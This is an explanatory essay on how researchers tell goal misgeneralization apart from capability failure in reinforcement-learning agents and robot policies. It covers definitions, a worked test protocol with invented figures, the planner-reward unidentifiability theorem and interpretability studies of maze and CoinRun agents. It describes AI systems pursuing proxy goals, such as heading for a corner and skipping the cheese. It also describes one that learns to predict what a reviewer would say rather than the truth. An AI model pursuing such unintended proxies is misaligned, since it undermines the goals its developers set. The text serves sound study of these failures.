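Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that books flights for Alice. It infers from two of her past choices how much she values cost, stops and night flights. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant infers 1, −5 and 2, which explain both choices equally well but lead it to book expensive night flights. Tuning this assistant means changing the three weights, which could make it book what Alice wants, so it has the capability and its goal has misgeneralized. It lacks the capability to pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because no weight represents them. In a neural network, nobody knows which weights to change, so tuning means further training and capability becomes a matter of degree.

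The two definitions can classify an agent differently when it cannot see the moved coin, most clearly in a level where the coin is invisible. An agent that had learned to seek coins might reasonably run to the end of the level, where coins had always been. Its reward would be low and its route would look goal-directed, so Langosco and colleagues' definition, taken literally, would count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition would not, because brief tuning could not teach an agent to aim for something it cannot see. The same problem could arise by accident in the original colour-and-shape maze, where the line was often invisible.

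An agent that recognises coins only beside a wall is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues' definition again implies goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues' definition implies it only if brief tuning is enough to make the agent collect moved coins. Suppose a new agent needs 100 million steps of training to collect 90% of moved coins. If the existing agent reaches that level after one million more steps, it was capable of the intended goal, and its goal has misgeneralized. If it needs 80 million, it has a capability failure. If it needs 20 million, the answer is unclear, because Shah and colleagues' definition sets no threshold for "brief".

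*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) gives an example of this ambiguity in robots. It examines two policies, π0 and π0.5, which mostly reach for the place where an object stood in training even after someone has moved it. In π0.5, the network's attention to the object's name follows the object to its new position, but in π0 it doesn't. The two policies make much the same mistake, but only π0.5 shows signs of having located the object. A correction that left the policy's weights unchanged raised success on a test with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, so in at least some of the failures the robot already had the skills it needed.

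The definitions can also give different results for the system that turns at walls. It performs the task "follow the walls" well, so its behaviour is consistent with that goal in Shah and colleagues' sense, but the method of Orseau and colleagues classifies it as a device. Shah and colleagues chose only examples with non-trivial tasks, so the experimenter has to judge whether following walls is non-trivial.

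### A worked protocol

An experiment should change the scenery and the goal separately before changing them together. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 robot policies with camera changes and moved targets as separate events. Moving the target caused the largest loss for 11 of the policies, but others were very sensitive to camera changes. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the original view and 1.3% when it started with a changed view. *LIBERO-MAX* also recorded whether the robot came within 18 centimetres of the place that triggered the change. In some of the failures after a camera change, X-VLA often struggled to approach its target, while another policy usually got close before failing.

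The following example, with invented numbers, applies the same idea to a maze agent. In training, the cheese is always in the top right corner. The experimenter then tests the agent on 1,000 unseen mazes per condition, excluding mazes where the agent cannot reach the cheese or can reach the corner only by passing through the cheese. The table shows which place the agent reaches first. It also shows "wasted moves", which are moves into a wall or straight back to the previous square. These measure competence without assuming any goal, whereas episode length cannot measure it when the agent's destination is unknown.

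| Invented test | Cheese first | Corner first | Neither | Wasted moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 97% | Same place | 3% | 4% |
| New background | 31% | Same place | 69% | 58% |
| Cheese moved | 12% | 84% | 4% | 5% |
| New background and cheese moved | 8% | 24% | 68% | 57% |
| Random moves, cheese moved | 7% | 6% | 87% | 70% |

With a new background, the agent usually fails to reach the cheese and wastes most of its moves. Only the background has changed, and it doesn't affect reward, so this is a perceptual distractor failure. The test provides no evidence about whether the agent's goal is the cheese or the corner, because both are in the same place.

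With the cheese moved, the agent wastes hardly more moves than before and usually goes to the corner, which supports goal misgeneralization. In 12% of mazes, however, it reaches the cheese before the corner. To check whether this happens by accident, the experimenter repeats the test with the cheese invisible. If the agent still crosses the cheese's square before reaching the corner in 11% of mazes, chance could easily explain the difference, and there is no sign that seeing the cheese affects the agent.

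When both things change, the agent reaches the cheese in 8% of mazes. In reward alone, this is close to the 12% with only the cheese moved, but the main problem is now a loss of competence. The wrong goal is still partly visible, because the agent reaches the corner before the cheese four times as often as random movement does, and in three quarters of the mazes where it reaches either place. An experimenter who ran only the combined test might blame perception for everything, but repairing perception completely would raise success only to 12%, because the agent would go to the corner instead.

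Other results would have supported other diagnoses:

| Cheese | Corner | Competence | Diagnosis supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Intact | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | Intact | Goal misgeneralization |
| Low | Low | Poor | Capability failure |
| Low | Low | Intact | The agent may be pursuing a proxy that nobody has measured |

In the last case, the experimenter should look at where the agent ends up and test a new guess on fresh mazes. If the agent copes with each change separately but fails when both occur together, the changes probably compound each other, as combined distractions did in the Distracting Control Suite.

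The experimenter should also report the results for each training seed separately. If one agent always goes to the cheese and another always goes to the corner, their average result looks the same as that of two agents that choose at random.

A final step tests Shah and colleagues' extra condition. The experimenter trains a copy of the agent and a new agent on mazes where the cheese has moved but the background is unchanged, each for 1% of the original training time. If the copy then reaches the cheese in 91% of fresh mazes and the new agent in 9%, the original agent was capable of the intended goal, and its failure is goal misgeneralization under both definitions. If the copy needed 70% of the original training time to do as well, the failure would still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

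## Can behaviour alone settle which failure occurred?

After Shah's team flipped the sphere agent's view, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. *Goal Misgeneralization* treats this as a loss of competence, but a sceptic could answer that the agent was still competent and had the odd goal of being exactly there. The same redescription works for any broken agent. An agent that keeps walking into a wall could be said to have the goal of touching the wall, and one that moves erratically could be said to have the goal of making those exact movements.

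The reader who gave the planning-robot example under Mikulik's note also discussed this objection. Someone who assumed that such a robot plans perfectly could infer a different reward for which its clumsy movements are ideal, and conclude that the robot had the wrong goal. The reader thought this went too far in practice, but conceded that there seems to be no principled way to divide an imperfect agent's behaviour into capabilities and preferences.

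### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function describes what the person values. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

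Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The proof does not assume that the agent is human.

The theorem undermines both diagnoses. Under it, a stuck agent could have the corner as its goal, and the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin could have the coin as its goal but a planner that is bad at reaching coins anywhere except at the right-hand end. In that case, the CoinRun agent's apparent goal misgeneralization would be a capability failure.

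The corridor agent from the discussion of distractors is small enough to work through in full. It walks to the coin when the background is black and stands still when the background is white. The natural explanation is that it pursues the coin and the white background disables it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy, including this one:

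- **Indifferent planner, zero reward:** Every action is worth 0, and the planner produces the agent's policy regardless.
- **Greedy planner, reward for obedience:** The agent gets 1 point for doing whatever its policy does in that situation and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for obedience:** The agent loses 1 point for doing what its policy does and gets 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

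For the corridor agent, the reward for obedience looks like this:

| Situation | Walk left | Walk right | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black background, coin on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black background, coin on the right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White background, coin on the left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White background, coin on the right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The greedy planner picks the 1 in each row, which reproduces the agent's behaviour. With the signs reversed, the anti-greedy planner picks the −1 in each row and produces the same behaviour. Under the indifferent and greedy explanations, the agent has zero regret, so it has not failed. Under the anti-greedy explanation, it loses a point at every step, even when it reaches the coin. No further test of the corridor agent could separate these explanations, because they all predict the same action in every situation.

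### Why simplicity does not help

The usual preference for the simplest explanation may not rule these out, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit some policy take 1,000 bits to write down. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward, which takes perhaps 20 bits, gives a program for the policy itself. Turning that policy into one of the degenerate pairs takes perhaps 30 more bits. Each degenerate pair therefore needs at most about 1,050 bits, close to the minimum of 1,000.

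The argument holds in any programming language that can express these steps briefly. A contrived language could encode the right explanation as a single 0, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a reasonable language.

It follows that simplicity does not single out the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it also favours a wrong one, because the right explanation of a person would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. This stronger claim does not follow, and a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour.

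The conjecture is less convincing for a maze agent, because "take the shortest path to the corner" may be the shortest description of its behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, but the choice of programming language could reverse such a small difference.

Simplicity is also nearly useless for telling a goal from its opposite. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet at poker while holding a very strong hand. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

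Forbidding the three degenerate pairs would not solve the problem, because someone could mix them. For example, the corridor agent could have an indifferent planner on black backgrounds and a greedy planner on white ones.

### A milder problem that more tests can solve

When the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner behave alike. This is a different ambiguity that can arise even if everyone agrees the agent is competent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied it by assuming the agent always acts optimally and asking which rewards fit its behaviour.

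Some ambiguity about an agent's goal is permanent. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an optimal agent does, so these versions are the same goal in different units. A reward that is equal everywhere also fits any behaviour. The rest of the ambiguity arises when two goals don't conflict in a particular environment, and an experimenter can remove it by choosing more environments. Amin and Singh proved that a small, logarithmic number is enough if the experimenter can freely change how actions lead from one state to another. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list, repeatedly picking the most informative environment works nearly as well as the best strategy.

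Moving the cheese is an experiment of this kind. If an optimal agent then walks to the empty corner, it cannot be pursuing cheese alone. Further mazes could test whether it seeks the top right corner or something else, such as the point farthest from its start.

Testing the agent in more mazes would not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Amin and Singh's result assumes that the agent behaves optimally, but an experimenter cannot assume this when testing whether the agent has lost its competence. An experimenter who assumed that the corridor agent was optimal would have to conclude that its goal is to stand still on a white background.

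Behavioural data gives only limited information about how even a competent agent will act in new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on that information, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent observes everything, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built from language models.

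One experiment shows how hard it can be to diagnose the failure from behaviour. Researchers asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

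Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, but the model might also have placed a small value on keys, as the agent in Keys and Chests seemed to. Occasional distraction by a conspicuous object and a weak preference for it would produce much the same counts.

### What people add when they judge an agent

In another comment under Mikulik's note, a reader asked why we should describe robustness on two axes if nobody can split behaviour into a goal and a skill. Someone replied that the theorem rules out the split only for someone who observes behaviour and makes no further assumptions. People routinely have more information. They can often tell whether another person failed through incompetence or ill intent, and they can investigate a machine by tuning it or changing its prompt.

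Armstrong and Mindermann accept the point about people. People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which the paper calls "normative assumptions". In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) later wrote that the result is neither irrelevant nor a form of radical scepticism. He hoped that a few labelled examples, such as one case of a bias marked as a bias, might teach a machine enough to interpret everything people have written about their preferences. But he also described a pessimistic scenario in which biases and preferences are so entangled in the brain that the examples don't generalise, however intelligent the machine is. People's skill at reading each other doesn't show which scenario is right, because they do this partly by projecting their own preferences onto others.

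That projection is harder to justify for a neural network. Diagnosing the game-playing agents' failures requires weaker assumptions. If flipping the view does not change what an agent pursues, the stuck sphere agent has lost competence. If moving the coin does not change how well an agent can reach places in a level, the CoinRun agent has not lost its skill at moving, though it may fail to recognise the coin. Both assumptions are plausible because the agents' weights stayed the same, but neither follows from the agents' actions. The agents-and-devices test used by Langosco and colleagues also relies on assumptions, because its user decides beforehand which goals are possible and how an agent would pursue them.

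Tuning, which Shah and colleagues use to define capability, goes further than judgement because it produces new evidence about how easily the agent's policy changes. The amount of training needed can be measured and would help predict how hard the failure is to repair, even if a sceptic interpreted the result differently, for example by saying that training gave the agent a new goal.

But tuning alone cannot settle which failure occurred. The corridor agent stands still on a white background because of one bad weight, which a little training on white backgrounds would probably correct. If it did, the agent would count as already capable of reaching the coin under Shah and colleagues' definition. The agent also performs the task "stand still" perfectly. Only the definition's requirement that the task be non-trivial, which is a matter of judgement, keeps this from counting as goal misgeneralization.

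### Measuring the skill behind an odd goal

In a comment on Mikulik's note, William_S sought a measure of competence that depends less on human judgement, and proposed counting the training steps a fresh system needs to match the agent's performance on the agent's inferred reward.

This measure answers the simplest form of the objection well, even if we grant the odd goal. Suppose the corridor agent's goal really is to stand still on white backgrounds. A fresh agent rewarded for that would learn it almost immediately, so the corridor agent shows hardly any competence by this measure. A fresh agent rewarded for reaching the end of CoinRun levels would take far longer, because it would first have to learn to get past monsters and gaps. The measure separates the two cases even if we count both agents as achieving their goals.

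The weak step is inferring the reward, which requires an assumption about the planner. If the method assumes optimal behaviour and allows any reward, it may return a reward for doing whatever the agent already does. Suppose a broken agent takes an arbitrary but fixed action in each of 10,000 situations. A fresh agent rewarded for copying those actions might need a long time to learn them all, and the measure would then wrongly rate the broken agent as skilled. If the method instead returned a reward of zero, the fresh agent would need no training. The proposal works only with some restriction on which goals count, such as reaching a place or collecting a kind of object.

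Another approach is to measure capability separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a method, developed by Everitt and others, that estimates what an agent can do in controlled environments, calculates the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compares this with what it does. The paper gives the example of a "cheese-craving stone". A stone cannot move, so staying still is the best it can do to get cheese, but it would stay still anyway, and its behaviour provides no evidence that it wants cheese. The same is true of an agent that cannot leave a corner.

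Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. Observers also have to decide how finely to describe a goal, for instance whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. This is a reason to state the candidate goals and the assumptions about competence along with any diagnosis. Some diagnoses are still better than others, because some descriptions predict an agent's behaviour in new levels much better than others the experimenter might have written down beforehand.

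### When training data fit two goals

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) returned to the milder problem of two goals that fit the same behaviour. They asked whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts the developers cannot check.

A training environment has "goal-environment ambiguity" between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one. The cheese maze, with the cheese always in the corner during training, fits this description.

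The lemma on goal misgeneralization concerns a training method that may produce any agent that acts optimally throughout training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the unintended goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so the method may produce it. It does very badly on the intended goal where the two goals diverge.

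The lemma shows that the failure may occur but doesn't give its probability. It also assumes that the developers have no reason to expect the method to produce one optimal agent rather than another. Real training methods favour some outcomes over others, as the preference of Brown and Young's agents for certain shapes illustrates, and a method that favoured the intended goal could prevent the failure. The lemma does show that correct rewards alone cannot guarantee the intended goal when the data also fit another goal.

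The definition of ambiguity is also strict. Keys and Chests doesn't meet it, because an agent whose only goal is to collect keys doesn't need to open chests. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers more realistic training, in which the agent is slightly suboptimal and the goals conflict in a few levels.

Friedl and colleagues' result doesn't answer the redescription objection. They define goal misgeneralization as acting optimally for some other goal in the new situations while doing very badly on the intended one, and they don't limit what that other goal can be. Taken literally, their definition would include the corridor agent, which acts optimally for the goal of standing still. It therefore needs a restriction on goals, for the same reason William_S's measure does.

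Their example of code review shows that even the milder problem can be hard to solve in practice. Developers train a system to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different predictions only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A test to distinguish them therefore requires someone who knows the right answer where the engineer would get it wrong, which is harder than moving a piece of cheese and seeing whether the agent finds it. Developers could plant subtle faults themselves, but such a test would cover only the kinds of fault they had thought of.

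## What does the inside of the network add?

An agent that runs past a coin may not have seen it, or may have seen it and gone elsewhere, and its behaviour is often consistent with both explanations. Experimenters can help to distinguish them by recording every number the network computes. If nothing in the network responds when the coin is moved, the agent cannot be seeing it. The agent may also run past even though part of the network does respond, in which case the failure occurs somewhere between perceiving the coin and acting.

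Later layers may ignore a response found inside the network, so researchers also change that response and check whether the agent's actions change. A model that only predicts behaviour doesn't provide this evidence. Brown and Young represented an agent with ten numbers that predict its choices well, but this doesn't show that the network contains anything like them.

### A signal for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers.

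About halfway through, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 learned channels. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, called activations, that works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers inspected these maps and found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

To find out whether the agent uses this signal, the researchers recorded the activations of the 11 channels in one maze and inserted them into the network while it processed another. If the channels matter because they track the cheese, the swap should change the agent's actions mainly when the cheese is in a different place in the two mazes. The researchers tested this at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action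 in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The cheese position encoded in these channels therefore influences the agent's actions, although the 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

Changing a single activation could redirect the agent. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, the agent often ignored the cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation.

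### Several goals, or poor eyesight?

The agent's behaviour also shows that it could notice cheese in unfamiliar places. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is also the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

Using three features of the maze raised the accuracy of the predictions to 82.4%, which removed more than a third of the errors. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was near the top right corner, a few steps from the decision square, and close to that square in a straight line. The distance to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

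Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and that the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues. An agent that detected cheese only inside the training region could not behave this way.

The experiment with channel 55 suggests that later layers weigh the cheese signal against the agent's tendency to head for the corner. Setting the activation directly bypasses the step of recognising cheese in the picture, yet the agent still sometimes ignored the target, especially when it was far from the usual path to the corner. This is evidence against the idea that the network recognises cheese less well the farther the cheese is from the corner. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an edit to one channel may be weaker than the signal from real cheese.

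Whether the agent has "several goals" depends partly on how we describe it. It could also be described as having a single goal that gives some value to the corner and more to nearby cheese, and behaviour can't rule this out because of the planner and reward problem. There is stronger support for the narrower finding that information about the cheese influences the agent's decisions and that the layout helps predict whether the agent will act on it.

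This finding may not apply to every maze agent. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks with different cheese regions. The two with the smallest regions, a single corner square and the 2 by 2 block containing it, did not pursue cheese outside the top right area at all, and Mini and colleagues left them out of their comparison. The agent trained with cheese only in the exact corner may therefore be unable to recognise it elsewhere.

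### What the maze study left unexplained

Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent only partially. They measured success by the average probability per step that the agent would take the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At a constant 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

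They also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activations. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. The "top-right vector" is the difference between its activations in a maze with an open path to the far top right and in the original maze, which has no such path.

| Change to the activations | Effect at the decision square |
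|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The agent is much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | The agent is more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | The agent is no less likely to head for the corner |

The four changes did not all work, as they should have if each vector simply turned a goal up or down. In most mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to remove the signal that cheese is at a particular place, not a general goal of reaching cheese.

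A stricter test of the 11 channels gave a weaker result. The researchers swapped activations as before but averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% when the cheese positions were random and 0.88% when they matched. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the position of the cheese made little difference. Averaging over all squares probably hides some of the effect, because the cheese matters most where paths separate.

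### An actor and a critic with different proxies

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. They gave it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic had learned to predict reward from position in the level, since its estimates were much higher at the end than elsewhere and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

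They then tested whether the actor, which chooses the actions, shared the critic's proxy, which was the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of this wall, where the coin had been in training. Once they made the wall passable, an actor with the same proxy would have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so the actor's proxy was moving right.

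The agent might seek coins but recognise them only beside a wall. It would then have a reason to stay near the wall, and it did not stay there. However, it might have moved on to look for a coin farther to the right, so the experiment rules out the wall as its destination but not a search for coins. The experiment also tested only what the agent did, not what its network detected.

An actor's proxy can differ from that of the critic that trained it. During training, each step to the right brought the agent closer to the wall and tended to raise the critic's estimate, so the actor was encouraged to move right wherever it was. The wall was solid and the coin ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic had any experience of the space beyond. After training, the critic's low estimate for that space cannot turn the actor back. Langosco and colleagues point out that this kind of mismatch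 could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

Later work makes the mismatch less surprising. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share the image-processing part of the network with agents whose actor and critic each have their own. In Procgen games, the separate networks specialised. Compared with the shared version, the critic's network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's network held more information about the agent's actions, and the critic's held less.

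Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor needs to know only whether that part is defective. To estimate future reward, the critic also needs to know about the parts still to come. The study did not test whether the two networks learn different wrong goals, but it gives a reason they might. An experimenter who tries to infer an agent's goal from its critic may therefore find a goal that the agent doesn't pursue.

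### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

Langosco and colleagues also made a saliency map of the critic's estimate, like the one that highlighted the scoreboard for the Sonic agent. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such maps can be misleading about what an agent is looking at.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three plausible claims of their own by changing the state of a game and checking whether the saliency map changed as expected.

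In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. People often say that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and one agent's saliency map did highlight such a tunnel. But the highlighting depended on the tunnel's location. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel to another part of the screen, it stood out less, even when they moved the ball and paddle as well. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should have highlighted the tunnel just as much in either place.

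The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as prominent on the saliency map as the player's character. The researchers fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. A saliency map may therefore show that an agent responds to an irrelevant input without showing how much changing that input would hurt the agent's performance.

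In the third test, enemies near the player seemed to stand out more than distant ones, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. The researchers measured this, then moved the enemies, and found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how much it stood out.

One reason for such errors is that many saliency methods blur or cover part of the picture. This produces images that the game would never draw, and the network may respond to them in unusual ways. Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and one training method, but their examples show that a map alone cannot establish what an agent has learned. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then testing them by experiment. Covering the scoreboard was such a test in the study of the Sonic agent. In CoinRun, the comparison of images with and without the coin is better evidence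 than the map because it varied the coin itself.

### Robots that register the instruction but don't follow it

Recent studies of robots give clearer examples of information that is present in a network but doesn't determine what the robot does. The robots receive camera images and a written instruction. Their failures look much like goal misgeneralization, but the robots learn mainly from demonstrations instead of rewards, so the studies don't provide direct evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

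*Encoded but Not in Control* tested four robot policies in simulation with instructions changed to name a different object. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that recover information from a network's activations. The probes identified the newly requested object with high accuracy, so the networks had encoded the change.

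The instruction also had some effect on behaviour. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated sentence, one policy, π0.5, completed 64.9% of a set of tasks instead of 98.2%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly reports that π0.5 needed an object's name to start a task, but that changing the name had no detectable effect on where its arm ended up.

These robots can see and move well enough. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot whose instruction had been changed still reached competently for the original fruit in all ten attempts. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a policy that had chosen the wrong object kept tracking it when it moved, so the policy was still using its camera to guide the arm.

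Even so, the probes don't show that the robots had located the requested object. A network can store the word "peach" without connecting it to the peach in the picture. *Encoded but Not in Control* found signs of this, in that the network's attention for the new target word could remain on the original object. The robots may therefore have understood the word but failed to connect it to the right object. That is different from not seeing the object at all, and it isn't a clear case of seeing the right object and preferring another.

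Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to diagnose individual failures from the network's activations. If a robot closes its gripper just short of a bowl, for example, it may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close the gripper too early. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers label a feature if it is reliably active in a recognisable situation, such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper about to close". If "gripper about to close" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, the method diagnoses an early decision to close.

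The researchers tested some of the labels by holding a feature at a high value while the robot was moving. For 12 of 14 movement features in a policy called OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the labelled direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the features controlled movement along the labelled axis but in the opposite direction. Holding one feature high reduced movement in its labelled direction from 36% of steps to 6%. An experimenter who knew only when this feature was active would have predicted an increase.

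The method detected failures much better than it explained them. In simulation, it caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. But it identified the correct type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π0.5's. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their labels, which cover too few stages of the tasks. For now, such tools can warn that a robot is failing, but they can't reliably distinguish a misperception from a bad decision.

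### A policy that people can read in full

People can read some policies directly, without probes. SYMPOL trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to choose an agent's actions. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) first presented a case study with SYMPOL, and the 2026 thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* includes it again. The agent in the case study is the one that crosses a small grid with lava and gets stuck when the lava or the goal moves.

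Each branch in its tree depends on whether a particular object is in a particular square of the 3 by 3 area the agent can see. The researchers read the tree and found that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. These rules lead to the goal in the single training layout. The tree also showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around lava, which explains why it gets stuck in new layouts.

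Both works present this as goal misgeneralization, but "brittle rule" seems a better description because the agent doesn't reliably reach some other destination when the layout changes. A short rule explains its behaviour, so the agent would probably count as a device under Orseau and colleagues' test, which would make this a capability failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition. The training also lacked the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization.

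The answer is less clear under Shah and colleagues' definition, because it depends on whether brief tuning would be enough for the agent to succeed. The researchers retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random places, and the new tree recognised the goal and solved the new layouts. This shows that the method can learn the task when the training is varied, but not that the original policy was close to being able to do it. Even though this policy can be fully inspected, the choice between "wrong goal" and "brittle rule" still depends on the definition.

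Reading the tree was still useful because it revealed which changes would cause trouble before anyone tested them. Policies that people cannot read, such as neural networks, also got stuck in the new layouts, but their failure alone doesn't show that they had learned to follow the wall. They may have memorised the route, for example.

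## Do the same remedies work for both failures?

The agent that followed the wall stopped getting stuck once its training included goals and lava in random places. When a change in training fixes a failure, that is evidence about the cause. If varying the backgrounds fixes the failure, background pixels were probably disrupting the agent. If moving the coin fixes it, the agent had probably learned a proxy, such as the coin's usual place.

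The corridor agent shows why each change fixes only one failure. The coin changed sides throughout training, but only changing the background could have corrected the weight that makes the agent stand still against a white background.

Now suppose the experimenter varies the background but always puts the coin on the right. Whenever a bright background makes the agent stand still, it misses the coin, so training reduces the faulty weight. But an agent that always walks right collects every coin in training, and nothing teaches it to turn left. The possible results are:

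| What varies in training | Test with a new background | Test with the coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | May stand still | May walk to the coin's old place |
| Background | Walks to the coin | May walk to the coin's old place |
| Coin's position | May stand still | Walks to the coin |
| Both | Walks to the coin | Walks to the coin |

The table follows from how training changes weights. Training agents in all four ways in a single game would test it directly.

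Varying the backgrounds helps real agents less completely than the table suggests, though the KAGE-Bench agents lost far less of their success rate after training on three background colours instead of one. Other remedies for distractors change how the agent processes images rather than changing the levels, for example by using a depth camera to blank out irrelevant pixels. These remedies give the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level if the two are always in the same place.

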